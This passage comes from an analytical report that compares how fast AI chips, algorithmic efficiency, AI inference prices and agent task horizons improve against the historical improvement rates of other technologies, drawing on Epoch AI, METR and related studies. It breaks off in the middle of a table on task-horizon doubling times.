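Nordhaus's data offer the most direct comparison because they measure the cost of computing. His rates average 0.47 a year from 1945 to 2006, slightly higher than the 0.40 for AI chips but within the interval for that estimate. From 1985 to 2006, ordinary computers improved at 0.61 to 0.74, well above the interval. AI chips have improved much faster than CPUs have since 2015, but those CPUs improved slowly, with a k between those of milling machines and electric motors. The comparison with Nordhaus's data is inexact because he includes operating costs and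 uses benchmark tests, while Epoch AI uses purchase prices and peak speeds.

Genewein and colleagues report that computing per dollar grew by a factor of 1.5 a year (k = 0.41) over six decades. Nordhaus's rates from 1965, followed by Coyle and Hampton's GPU rates, give nearly the same average for 1965–2022 (k = 0.42). By this measure, AI hardware is still improving at about the long-run pace of computing, although CPUs fell behind it.

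## Algorithmic efficiency in machine learning and in older algorithms

Higher algorithmic efficiency also reduces the cost of getting a given result from computing. Training an equally good model with half the FLOP saves as much money as buying chips that are twice as fast at the same price. Algorithmic efficiency is only partly an intensive measure, because the amount of computation a given result takes depends to some extent on how many chips are bought.

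The main estimates of efficiency gains in machine learning range from about 1.7 times a year (k = 0.52) to nearly 60 times (k = 4.04), though some results for single tasks or small models fall outside this range. The lowest main estimate is within the range measured for other technologies, and the highest is far above it. Much of the spread comes from differences in what researchers measure.

### Image recognition

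The basic method is to choose a fixed level of performance, find the least training compute anyone had used to reach it by each date, and fit a straight line to the logarithm of that compute over time. As with falling costs, k is the slope with its sign reversed.

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) measured newer neural networks against AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the current wave of interest in the field. On ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, AlexNet's five best guesses included the right label 79.1 percent of the time. They trained the newer networks from scratch and recorded how much computation each had used when it first matched that score. By 2019, the best one needed 44 times less than AlexNet, because it made 22 times fewer passes through the photographs and each pass took half as much computation.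 Efficiency doubled every 16 months, which is a k of 0.52.

The result depends somewhat on how long the original developers trained AlexNet. The network had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and if they had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold. Over seven years, that lowers k by only about 0.05. The same kind of choice matters much more in comparisons that span only a year or two, as some of Hernandez and Brown's others do. The values of k below are calculated from their doubling times.

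| Task | Gain | Period | k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, AlexNet level | 44 times | 2012–2019 | 0.52 |
| Images, level of a stronger 2015 network | 10 times | 4 years | 0.49 |
| Translation, first pair of models | 61 times | 3 years | 1.4 |
| Translation, second pair of models | 9 times | 1 year | 2.1 |
| Go | 8 times | 1 year | 2.1 |
| Dota (a video game) | 5 times | 2 months | 10 |

Hernandez and Brown warn that the Go and Dota figures mostly reflect the work of single research groups and so are not comparable with the progress of a whole field.

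Counting FLOP instead of dollars separates better algorithms from other kinds of progress. In a public contest, the cost of training a network to the level in the second row fell 184-fold in less than a year, from $2,323 to $12.60, but part of that drop came from cheaper cloud computing, faster chips and better utilization.

A later study of image recognition, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), found a higher rate of 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, with an 80 percent interval of 0.244 to 0.775, according to Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*. That is a factor of 2.5 a year, or k = 0.92 (0.56 to 1.78). Genewein and colleagues cite both studies for a rate of 3 times a year, which they describe as about twice Moore's law. Both central estimates are lower than that. Twice their hardware rate of 1.5 times a year would also be lower, at 2.25 times a year, because doubling a growth rate squares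 the yearly factor.

### Language models

The most cited estimate for language models comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), who analyzed hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of about 3 a year (k = 1.10). Their work covers only pre-training, the first and usually largest stage, in which a model learns to predict text. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter post that gives its author's own views, the 95 percent interval with updated data runs from a factor of 1.5 to a factor of 64 a year.

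Compute and algorithms improved together over those years, so it is hard to tell which made the models better. The 2024 study handled this with a statistical model in which software quality depends only on the date, but some developers have better methods than others at any given time. Parker Whitfill argued that this could bias the result in either direction, and that true growth might be as much as nine times slower. If that ratio applies to k, the rate would be about 0.12. His later estimate with two colleagues is again 3 times a year, with an interval of 2 to 40.

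Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to separate the two influences by studying families of models that share a training recipe and differ in size. Most benchmarks become too easy within a few years, so the researchers first built a common scale from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between its capability and the benchmark's difficulty. They then relate capability to training compute F by

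capability = s × ln F + b

Here s is the gain in capability from more compute, and b represents the quality of the algorithms and data. Within a family b stays the same, so the slope of the line gives s. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. To get that much extra capability from compute alone, a developer would have to increase ln F by 0.297/s. The efficiency rate is therefore

k = (yearly rise in b) / s

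With an average s of 0.168, k is 1.77, or about 6 times a year.

The weak point is s, which comes from only 12 models in three families of Meta's Llama models.

| Family used to estimate s | s | Efficiency gain per year | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 5 times | 2–10 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4 times | 1–10 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20 times | 7–50 |

A smaller s means that compute contributes less, so the estimated contribution of algorithms is larger. The combined range runs from 1 times a year, which is no progress, to 50 times a year, which is a k of 3.9. Ho and colleagues are more suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but found no strong reason to drop it.

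The estimated rate is higher, about 9 times a year (3 to 40), when based on the models with the highest b at each date instead of the most capable ones. This estimate may be too high, because a model whose compute is underestimated appears to have unusually good algorithms and is more likely to set a record.

Direct comparisons of models give similar rates. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but scores much higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Epoch AI infers from the relationship between compute and MMLU scores that algorithmic efficiency improved by a factor of 2 to 5 a year.

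*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates, with halving times of 8 months (k = 1.04), 6 months (k = 1.39) and 7.5 months (k = 1.11). Their similarity is weaker support than it seems, because the first is an estimate of training compute, the second is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, and the third comes from the price of running models.

None of these estimates fully covers post-training, the later stages when developers teach a model to follow instructions or to reason at length. Ho and Berg (2025) put the gain from early reasoning models at roughly 10 times on some science and mathematics tests. That is a single step, not a yearly rate, and reasoning models use more computation per answer. The newsletter post's best guess, allowing for post-training, is 10 times a year (80 percent interval 2 to 50), or k = 2.3.

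### Catching up with an existing model

The highest estimates describe catch-up, which is how fast the compute needed for a given level of performance falls after someone first reaches it. Frontier progress is how much newer methods improve the best models at a given amount of compute, or equivalently, how much more compute developers would have needed to build today's best models with older methods. Nobody trains models that capable with older methods, so researchers have to estimate the compute by extrapolation.

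Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, measured catch-up for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. Scher set thresholds five points apart on an index of ten benchmarks and, for each threshold, identified the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model. The median rate is 16 times a year (k = 2.78), and an average weighted toward the better-documented thresholds is 57 times a year (k = 4.04).

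Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, from the same developer, and beat it with roughly a tenth of the training compute. At that pace, training efficiency would improve about 40-fold a year.

There are several reasons for catch-up to be faster than frontier progress:

- The second developer can learn from the first model's output. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the capability of a model called BERT and took only 3 percent as much compute to train. Someone still had to train BERT first, so the two together took 103 percent.
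- The second developer knows that the level is attainable, and sometimes how.
- The first model to reach a level may have got there through sheer size. Claude 3.7 Sonnet appeared about a week after Grok 3, reached the same threshold and, by Scher's data, used far less compute. No field improves that much in a week.

Catch-up can also miss progress, since it counts only gains made after someone first reaches a level of performance. Hernandez and Brown suggest that playing Go at the level of AlphaGo, the program that beat top professionals, could have taken a thousand times as much compute with a 2013 design. Catch-up leaves out this saving because the design improved before any program had reached that level.

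The catch-up rates are also unstable, ranging from 2 times to about 30,000 times a year for individual thresholds. GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute. Compounded over a year, that gain would be 5¹², or 244 million times, which Epoch AI gives as an example of an implausible rate. One critic of Scher's post argued that Grok 3 and another inefficient model had produced the high result. When Scher removed both, the weighted average fell to 44 times but the median stayed at 16. The critic also objected that newer models are better tuned to benchmarks and do more computation when they answer, neither of which reduces training compute. Scher's overall estimate is 20 times a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 200.

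Catch-up progress resembles the historical cost series, which track the cost of making something that already exists, while frontier progress is closer to the MIT domains, which track record performance. Comparing AI's catch-up rate with how fast the best available engines or batteries improved therefore favors AI.

### Gains that grow with scale

All of these estimates assume that an improvement saves the same proportion of compute for any model. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption experimentally in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* and found that it did not hold for the most important improvement of the period.

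Researchers first took a small transformer and replaced its newer components with older ones, one at a time. Most of the newer components improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the individual gains, including the gain from switching to the transformer itself, gives a factor of 21.7, but a model with all of the improvements was only 7.9 times as efficient because the gains partly overlap.

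They then compared transformers of different sizes with LSTMs, the usual design for language models before 2017. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level.

A simple model explains why the advantage grows. Let a network's error, above a minimum that no network can beat, fall with training compute C as A × C^(−a) for the old design and B × C^(−b) for the new one. To match a new network trained with compute C, the old design needs f times as much, where

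f = (A/B)^(1/a) × C^(b/a − 1)

If a and b are equal, the saving is the same at every size. If b is larger, the saving grows with C. When compute grows at a yearly rate g, measured efficiency then rises at

k = (b/a − 1) × g

even if nobody invents anything new. Gundlach and colleagues use a growth of 4.1 times a year in training compute, which is a g of 1.41. If b were 1.35 times a, efficiency would appear to rise by more than 60 percent a year because of larger budgets alone.

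Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their results to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for typical large models of 2023:

| Source of gain, 2012–2023 | Factor |
|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352 |
| Better split of compute between model size and training data | 3.7 |
| All other changes they counted | 2.6 |
| Total | 3,360 |

The first two sources grow with scale and account for 88 percent of the total on a logarithmic scale. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of progress may have been worth only a factor of 20 (k = 0.30), less than the factor of 32 from Moore's law.

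The measured rate of improvement depends as much on the baseline as on the scale. A series of ever-larger modern transformers gains about 63 percent in efficiency each year when compared with LSTMs. The same series stays about twice as efficient as a slightly simpler transformer, so its growth rate against that baseline is zero.

Gundlach and colleagues put the average gain for the whole period at 2.1 times a year, compared with 2.83 for the 2024 study. That study found a total gain of 22,000 times. The yearly figures overstate the gap between the two results because they imply different numbers of years. Spread over 11 years, the two totals give rates of 2.1 and 2.5 times a year, or k = 0.74 and 0.91.

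These results rest on small experiments. The LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, according to Epoch AI, so the headline figure extrapolates the trend lines by about five orders of magnitude. A small error in an exponent would change it greatly. Researchers have also spent years learning to tune transformers and much less time on large LSTMs, so a well-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap.

The experiments also leave out better training data. The newsletter post attributes most of the progress to data, including text that other models generate, and points out that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which scale-dependent improvements cannot easily explain. Gundlach and colleagues report that most of the older web datasets in one large comparison were within a factor of three of one another. But they also note that newer datasets could matter more, citing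 a September 2026 piece by Patel and Han, *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*.

Part of the measured gain in algorithmic efficiency appears only when developers use more computation, which weakens the case for treating efficiency as an intensive measure, one that does not depend on scale. A ranking should therefore state the scale at which each rate was measured and the older method used for comparison.

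### Sorting, solvers and other older algorithms

Some older algorithms also brought gains that grow with the size of the task. A simple way to sort a list of n items takes a number of steps proportional to n², while quicksort, published in 1962, takes a number proportional to n log n on average. The gain is therefore roughly n / log₂ n. The last column below spreads it over 20 years, a period chosen only for illustration.

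| Items to sort | Approximate gain | k if spread over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 times | 0.23 |
| 1 million | 50,000 times | 0.54 |
| 1 billion | 33 million times | 0.87 |

The length of the list can therefore determine whether the same invention's rate of improvement is middling or faster than that of any measured technology. If lists also get longer each year, the gain over the old method keeps growing after the invention, as it does for transformers over LSTMs.

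Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, collected records for six fields: logic problems, game playing, factoring large numbers, physics simulations, operations research and machine learning. Overall, she found that gains from algorithms were roughly 50 to 100 percent as large as those from hardware. If hardware improved at the pace of Moore's law (k = 0.35), algorithms improved with a k of about 0.17 to 0.35.

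Few of the fields have a measure that converts directly to k. Chess programs gained about 50 Elo points a year over four decades, and hardware accounted for about half of that. Elo doesn't convert directly because it measures the chance of winning and rises roughly linearly when speed grows exponentially. The largest number ever factored grew by about 5.5 digits a year, again partly because of faster computers. Rates are easier to compare for solvers, the programs that search for answers to logic and planning problems, because researchers can run old and new versions on the same machine.

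Boolean satisfiability (SAT) solvers look for a combination of true and false values that meets a list of logical conditions. Engineers use them for tasks such as checking chip designs. Grace found that solvers improved by 5 to 15 percent a year (k = 0.05 to 0.14) in the 2007, 2009 and 2011 competitions, which timed each program on fixed hardware. Surveys in which researchers chose the problems afterwards show much faster progress. Grace considers competitions the better evidence because their organizers choose the problems before anyone knows which will show large gains.

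Mixed-integer programming solvers have improved far more quickly. They find the best plan when some quantities must be whole numbers, such as how many trucks to send on each route. Hernandez and Brown extended Robert Bixby's analysis of successive releases of two commercial solvers, tested on 1,892 real-world problems. Speed doubled every 13 months for 21 years (k = 0.64), a total gain of nearly 700,000 times, compared with about 1,500 times from Moore's law. Grace estimates that some of these solvers doubled in speed roughly every year (k = 0.69).

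Bixby headed the company behind one of the two solvers, which gave him a reason to show large gains. But the test stopped each search after 30,000 seconds, which made the early solvers look faster than they were. Hernandez and Brown know of no related field where more progress was measured over the period, so the record shows how fast an older algorithm can improve rather than the typical rate.

A broader survey by Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson (2021) covers 113 families of algorithms from computer science textbooks. Even on large problems, where better algorithms help most, only 43 percent of the families improved at least as fast as hardware.

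### Where machine learning ranks

Algorithmic efficiency in image recognition has improved at close to the fastest rate recorded for older algorithms, and in language models it has probably improved faster than that. Neither dataset of measured rates includes an algorithm, so the ranks below show where each rate would fall if it were added.

| Rate | k | Rank among the MIT domains | Rank among the cost series |
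|---|---|---|---|
| SAT solvers in competitions | 0.05–0.14 | 19th–26th of 31 | 6th–36th of 67 |
| Language models at small scale | 0.30 | 11th | 6th |
| Image recognition (Hernandez and Brown) | 0.52 | 2nd | 3rd |
| Mixed-integer programming | 0.64 | 2nd | 2nd |
| Language models (Gundlach and colleagues) | 0.74 | 1st | 2nd |
| Image recognition (Erdil and Besiroglu) | 0.92 | 1st | 1st |
| Language models (2024 estimate) | 1.10 | 1st | 1st |
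| Language models (Ho and colleagues) | 1.77 | 1st | 1st |
| Catch-up, median | 2.78 | 1st | 1st |

A rate that ranks first is not necessarily an outlier. The interval for the 2024 estimate starts at k = 0.41, which would rank fifth in both collections, and the range from Ho and colleagues starts at zero. Even Scher's interval for catch-up starts at 0.69, above every MIT domain but below DNA sequencing at 0.84. Some intervals from Ho and colleagues stay above 0.84. The one for models with the highest b starts at 1.10, and the one based on the Llama 3.1 family alone starts at 1.95. But neither allows for scale dependence, and they rely on only 12 and four Llama models, respectively.

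Comparing AI with other algorithms is fairer than comparing it with physical technologies, because software needs no new materials or factories and researchers can test old and new versions on the same hardware. Mixed-integer programming would rank second among the MIT domains, ahead of semiconductor memory and wireless telecommunication, so a high rank for AI there would partly reflect how quickly software in general can improve. The patent-based list includes software, but only with predicted improvement rates.

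Language models can also fairly be compared with the fastest older algorithm instead of the typical one, because researchers chose to study both fields after those fields had made large gains. At a k of 0.74 to 1.10, language models improved 1.2 to 1.7 times as fast as mixed-integer programming. Even this comparison somewhat favors language models, because Bixby's problems stayed the same for all 21 years, while researchers measured language models at larger scales as training budgets grew.

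## The price of a fixed level of AI performance

Cheaper chips and better algorithms lower the price a user pays for a given result from an AI model. Of the six AI measures, this price is closest in form to the 66 historical cost series. But it also depends on sellers' profit margins, competition and which result a researcher chooses to price. Published estimates of k range from about 0.5 to almost 7.

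### From 20 dollars to 7 cents

At the end of November 2022, a million tokens from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 cost $20. By October 2024, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B cost $0.07 and did better on MMLU, the broad test of knowledge, with a score of 75 against 64.8. Epoch AI lists the cheapest model at or above the GPT-3.5 level over those two years, counting three input tokens for every output token:

| Date | Cheapest model | Price per million tokens |
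|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | GPT-3.5 | $20.00 |
| March 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | $2.00 |
| November 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo, newer version | $0.75 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | $0.50 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.13 |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | $0.10 |
| October 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | $0.07 |

The price fell by a factor of 286, whose natural logarithm is 5.66. Counting the period as 23 months gives k = 2.95, or about a 19-fold drop per year. The exact dates are closer to 22 months apart, which gives k = 3.07, or a 21.5-fold drop per year.

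OpenAI's tenfold price cut in the first 14 weeks accounts for 41 percent of the total fall on a logarithmic scale. If the series started in March 2023 instead, k would be 2.12, which is a fall by a factor of 8.3 a year. Epoch AI's regression line through all seven prices falls by a factor of about 16 a year.

### Prices per token

Epoch AI repeated this analysis for several levels of performance on each of six benchmarks. The price of reaching a given level fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, with a median of 50 (k = 3.91). With only the data since January 2024, the median rises to 200 (k = 5.30).

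Judging by the fitted prices, the 900-fold annual decline is for matching GPT-4o's performance on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. It is based on four models released within seven months of 2024, during which the price fell 62-fold, from $7.50 to $0.12. At that rate, the price would fall 900-fold in a full year. The slowest rate, for GPT-3.5-level coding, covers 18 months. Epoch AI cautions that the fastest declines were recent and might not last.

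The result also depends on the benchmark. In mid-December 2024, the cheapest model that matched GPT-4o on the science questions was Microsoft's Phi 4, at $0.12. On the same day, the cheapest model at GPT-4o's level in Chatbot Arena, where people compare two chatbots' answers, cost $2.19, about 18 times as much. Phi 4 is not listed at that level, either because it ranked lower or because it had no rating.

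### Prices per task

Users care about finished work, and models differ in how many tokens they need for it:

price per task = price per token × tokens per task

k per task = k per token − yearly growth of ln(tokens per task)

Suppose one model costs $5 per million tokens and answers a question in 500 tokens, while a reasoning model costs $1 per million but uses 10,000. The reasoning model costs one-fifth as much per token, but its answer costs 1 cent instead of a quarter of a cent. Epoch AI left reasoning models out of its estimates of per-token prices for this reason.

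*The Price of Progress* calculates the cost of running each model on a benchmark by multiplying the tokens it used by their price at the time. The data cover April 2024 to November 2025. The main regressions include only models that no earlier model beat on both score and cost.

| Benchmark | Fall in price per year | 90 percent interval | k |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3 times | 2.4–11.5 | 1.67 |
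| Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7 times | 5.3–25.9 | 2.46 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software engineering) | 4.7 times | 0.7–32.2 | 1.54 |

The software estimate comes from only 13 data points, and its uncertainty interval includes the possibility of no progress. With all models included, the first two rates drop to factors of 3.8 and 7.0 a year.

Token counts explain part of the gap between these rates and Epoch AI's median of 50 times a year. Epoch AI checked six of its trends against the full cost of running the benchmark. In the most extreme case, the price fell 400 times a year per token but 200 times a year per evaluation. These two rates differ by 0.69 in k, while 50 times a year differs from 5 to 10 times a year by 1.6 to 2.3. For models that don't reason at length, most of the gap must therefore have other causes. *The Price of Progress* covers a later period, which leaves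 out the first price cuts after ChatGPT, and includes nearly ten times as many models per benchmark.

The number of tokens needed for a fixed level of performance can also fall. gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026), a blog post about Epoch AI's work, compares o4-mini and GPT-5.2, which both scored about 27 percent on a set of university-level mathematics problems. o4-mini used 43 million tokens in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 used 5 million in December. If the price per token had stayed the same, the price of that score would have fallen at a rate of about 25 times a year.

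The philosopher Toby Ord argues that much of the recent progress comes from models learning to make good use of longer outputs. Epoch AI accepts that harder tasks often take more steps, but expects efficiency gains to reduce the burden. Token use also varies between runs of the same task. In coding tasks where a model works through many steps on its own, *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) finds that the most expensive run on a problem costs about twice as much as the cheapest. A twofold error at one end of a one-year series changes k by 0.69, so a per-task estimate needs many runs.

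Epoch AI's newest estimate, also per task, is that the price falls by a factor of 13 a year (k = 2.56). Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, base this on the cheapest way to reach given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games such as chess. In their main example, the price fell much faster than that average. Answering a GPQA Diamond question with 75 percent accuracy cost about $0.30 with an o3 model in January 2025 and $0.0004 with GPT-5.6 Luna less than 18 months later. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, gives the drop as roughly 725-fold, which is a factor of more than 80 a year.

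The decline has also slowed. DonanımHaber's *Yapay zeka, neredeyse tarihteki tüm teknolojilerden daha hızlı ucuzluyor*, a Turkish news article on the same research, reports that prices on the five benchmarks fell by 66 percent a quarter at first and 32 percent a quarter two years later. These rates are equivalent to prices falling by a factor of 75 a year (k = 4.3) at first and 4.7 a year (k = 1.5) two years later.

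### Rising prices at the frontier

*The Price of Progress* found that running the best available model on the three benchmarks became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year, even as a fixed level of performance became cheaper. Both would happen if, for example, the price of computation fell tenfold but a slightly better score took a hundred times as much computation. The new record would then cost ten times as much as the old one.

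Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, attributes rising costs per task to models completing longer tasks, and estimates that the models still cost about 3 percent as much as human labor. Longer tasks cannot fully explain rising costs on a benchmark whose questions stay the same. Developers are getting higher scores on such benchmarks by using larger models and longer reasoning, which cost more. On GPQA Diamond, scores improve about half as fast when the cost of running the benchmark is held constant.

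### A price index for the whole market

Statistical agencies face a similar problem with computers and software, where the products on sale keep getting better. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, applies one of their methods, a hedonic index, to AI models. It estimates how much more buyers pay for more capable models at a given time, and uses this to separate changes in price from changes in quality:

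k = (price premium for capability × yearly gain in average capability) − yearly rise in average log price

Between January 2025 and July 2026, the first term was 0.58 and the second 0.07, so k was 0.51 per token (95 percent interval 0.11 to 0.89). The average posted price of the models on sale rose slightly, so the price of a fixed level of performance fell only because the models became more capable. About half of that fall came in two months when cheap new models appeared, and Zhu finds no fall from January to July 2026.

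This rate is far lower than Epoch AI's because the index covers the whole market, including models that are expensive for what they do. Zhu also tracked the cheapest models above fixed levels of capability, as Epoch AI does, and found values of k of 0.46 and 0.84. Half of the models on sale in January 2025 were already above the lower level, so the steep early price cuts had probably happened by then.

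The index is sensitive to how Zhu measures capability. Six of the ten benchmarks that anchor the scale show signs that models had seen the questions in training. Removing these six barely changes the ranking of models, but in one version of the estimate it lowers k from 0.89 to 0.38. The index also depends on which models are included. For 56 models whose usage in 2025 is known, k is 1.94, or 3.07 when popular models count for more.

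In August 2026, the abstract of Zhu's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) stated that the price per completed task had "stopped falling" because reasoning models used more tokens, but the November revision concludes only that the data do not establish a decline. Zhu had token counts from one date, July or August 2026, and applied them to every earlier month. The data also include only 14 of the 87 models that set Epoch AI's record-low costs, so they cannot contradict the estimate of a 13-fold decline per year.

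*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) groups models by market tier and reports rates similar to Zhu's. Prices halve every 1.10 years for economy models (k = 0.63) and every 1.55 years for mid-tier models (k = 0.45).

### Margins, competition and subsidies

A seller's price can fall even if its costs do not. If c is the cost of producing a result and m is the share of the price that the seller keeps as margin, the price is c / (1 − m). Over T years,

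k of price = k of cost + [ln(1 − m at the end) − ln(1 − m at the start)] / T

For example, a drop in margin from 80 to 20 percent cuts the price to a quarter if costs stay the same. This adds 0.69 to k if the drop happens over two years, but only 0.07 if it happens over 20. A seller that charges less than its costs has a negative margin, so the same formula covers subsidies.

*The Price of Progress* estimates the effect of competition by comparing all models with open-weight models, which any company can download and sell access to. Competition among these companies should keep margins on these models low. The table splits the fall in price on two benchmarks, expressed as values of k.

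| Part of the fall | GPQA Diamond | Mock AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Competition (all models minus open-weight models) | 0.14 | 0.91 |
| Cheaper hardware | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Remainder, credited to better algorithms | 1.17 | 1.19 |
| Total | 1.67 | 2.46 |

The remainder is a little over 3 times a year on both benchmarks, so most of the difference between the two totals may come from competition. The split is rough, since closed models could also have improved faster for technical reasons. The hardware row is based on reading Rahman's 30 percent a year as a fall in cost. If it is a rise in performance per dollar, the row should be 0.26 and the remainder about 0.1 higher.

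Epoch AI found no clear evidence that shrinking margins caused the price drops it measured. But in a 2024 post, the investment firm a16z named competition from open models as one cause of falling prices.

Several price changes in 2026 happened without a new model:

- OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80 percent on July 30, three weeks after its release, according to the newsletter Roko's Basilisk. If the $0.0004 in Roodman and Bye's example reflects the lower price, this one decision accounts for about a quarter of the 725-fold fall on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI may have found a cheaper way to run the model, but the price alone does not show that.
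- DeepSeek raised the price of V4-Pro three days after its general release, as the newsletter The Signal reports. At three input tokens per output token, the price went from $0.54 per million to $0.99, or $1.98 at peak times.
- Google is selling Gemini 3.7 Flash at half price until the end of December, also according to The Signal.

Tunguz claims in *There's not enough AI* that sellers are moving from subsidized prices to profitable ones. If so, rising margins could slow the price decline in the coming years, just as subsidies may have sped it up before.

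The average price customers pay also depends on which models they choose. Fortune (2026) reports that the average price American businesses paid fell from a peak of $1.15 per million tokens in March to $0.68 in September. Over the last weeks of that period, the share of usage going to frontier models fell from 53 to 45 percent. Part of the price drop therefore came from businesses choosing weaker models rather than from improvements in technology.

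### The same influences on older technologies

Many of the historical cost series record prices, so margins and competition affect them too, and governments subsidized some of the energy technologies. But every series in the Santa Fe database covers at least ten years, and over ten years the drop in margin from 80 to 20 percent would add only 0.14 to k. The same drop would add much more in an AI price series of two or three years.

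Temporary discounts have a lasting effect only on the AI estimates. Epoch AI's per-token method adds a price to the series only if it is lower than all earlier ones, so a promotional price that qualifies stays in the series after the promotion ends. *The Price of Progress* also drops price increases on existing models, which mostly occur when a cheap provider stops offering an old model. Farmer and Lafond's series include the years when prices rose.

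Some of the older series understate progress because they omit gains in quality. AI series can overstate it when a small model matches an older one on a benchmark because its developer trained it for that kind of test, but is worse at other work.

Older price series, such as those for ammonia and aluminum, each follow one product, whereas AI researchers can choose among many capability levels. On GPQA Diamond, *The Price of Progress* finds that the price fell by a factor of 31 per year for the highest range of scores (k = 3.43) and 1.7 per year for the lowest (k = 0.53). A level that only the newest models have reached usually starts from a very high price.

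### Rank among the historical cost series

Most estimates of how fast AI prices fall are well above 0.84, the rate for DNA sequencing and the highest in the cost series, but the slowest are not.

| Estimate | k | Interval or range | Rank among the cost series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per token, Epoch AI, since January 2024 | 5.30 | Not given | 1st of 67 |
| Per token, Epoch AI, median | 3.91 | 2.20–6.80 | 1st |
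| Per token, GPT-3.5 level | 3.07 | 2.12–3.07, by starting date | 1st |
| Per task, Roodman and Bye | 2.56 | 1.5–4.3, by period | 1st |
| Per task, mock AIME | 2.46 | 1.66–3.26 | 1st |
| Per task, GPQA Diamond | 1.67 | 0.90–2.44 | 1st |
| Per task, SWE-bench Verified | 1.54 | −0.39–3.47 | 1st |
| Per task, lowest GPQA Diamond scores | 0.53 | Not given | 3rd |
| Per token, Zhu's index | 0.51 | 0.11–0.89 | 3rd |

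The mathematics estimate is the clearest outlier, since even the low end of its interval is about twice the rate for DNA sequencing. The science estimate is only slightly above the DNA sequencing rate, and the software estimate is too uncertain to classify. Zhu's index is in the top tenth of all 66 series, but it would not be if the chemicals were left out, because the threshold would then be 0.58.

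Roodman and Bye say AI is getting cheaper four times as fast as DNA sequencing, six times as fast as computing and 18 times as fast as lithium batteries. These are ratios of k, and the first implies a k of about 0.64 for DNA sequencing. If Farmer and Lafond's value of 0.84 is used instead, AI is getting cheaper only about three times as fast as DNA sequencing. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* notes that the computing series in the comparison ends in 2001 and that AI prices from before 2023 are extrapolations.

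All of these ranks hold AI performance constant. Without adjusting for quality, the average posted price in Zhu's data rose by 0.07 a year. Ranked by this unadjusted price, as televisions are, AI would be 66th of 67, ahead of only nuclear electricity. That rank would describe AI's progress poorly, but it shows how much AI's first place depends on adjusting for quality.

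## The length of task an AI agent can complete

Price and efficiency rates track what it takes to get a fixed AI result. The task horizon tracks how difficult a result the best AI agents can get, so it is the AI measure closest to the record performance in the MIT domains. Published doubling times for the horizon range from about seven months down to three, or a k of 1.2 to 2.9, all faster than any measured rate for another technology. These may not be improvement rates in the same sense, because the horizon is expressed in human working time.

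### How METR builds the measure

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method:

1. Collect tasks. The original suite had 170, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four files. One of the longest is an eight-hour job of speeding up a program that tests trading strategies.
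2. Time skilled humans on them. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. Researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks themselves.
3. Run each AI agent on each task about eight times and count the successes.
4. Fit a curve that relates the agent's success rate to the logarithm of task length, and find the length at which it crosses 50 percent.
5. Plot the logarithm of that length against the release date of each frontier model. The slope of the line is k.

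The curve in step 4 is a logistic function. For a task that takes a human time t, the probability of success is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(ln h − ln t)))

When t equals h, p is 50 percent, so h is the task horizon. The parameter β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of one hour and a β of 0.86, for example, an agent would complete 12-minute tasks 80 percent of the time and five-hour tasks 20 percent of the time.

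GPT-2 (2019) has a horizon of 2 seconds by this method, and o3 (April 2025) has a horizon of 110 minutes. An exponential trend fits the horizons of the models in between well, with an R² of at least 0.96.

The horizon describes the difficulty of a task rather than how long the agent takes, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a human would. Short tasks do not add up to a long one. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, since many people could share the work. The horizon is an intensive measure because running twice as many agents on separate problems leaves it unchanged.

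### From doubling times to k

For a doubling time in days, k is 253 divided by the number of days.

| Trend | Doubling time | k | 95 percent interval for k | Factor per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
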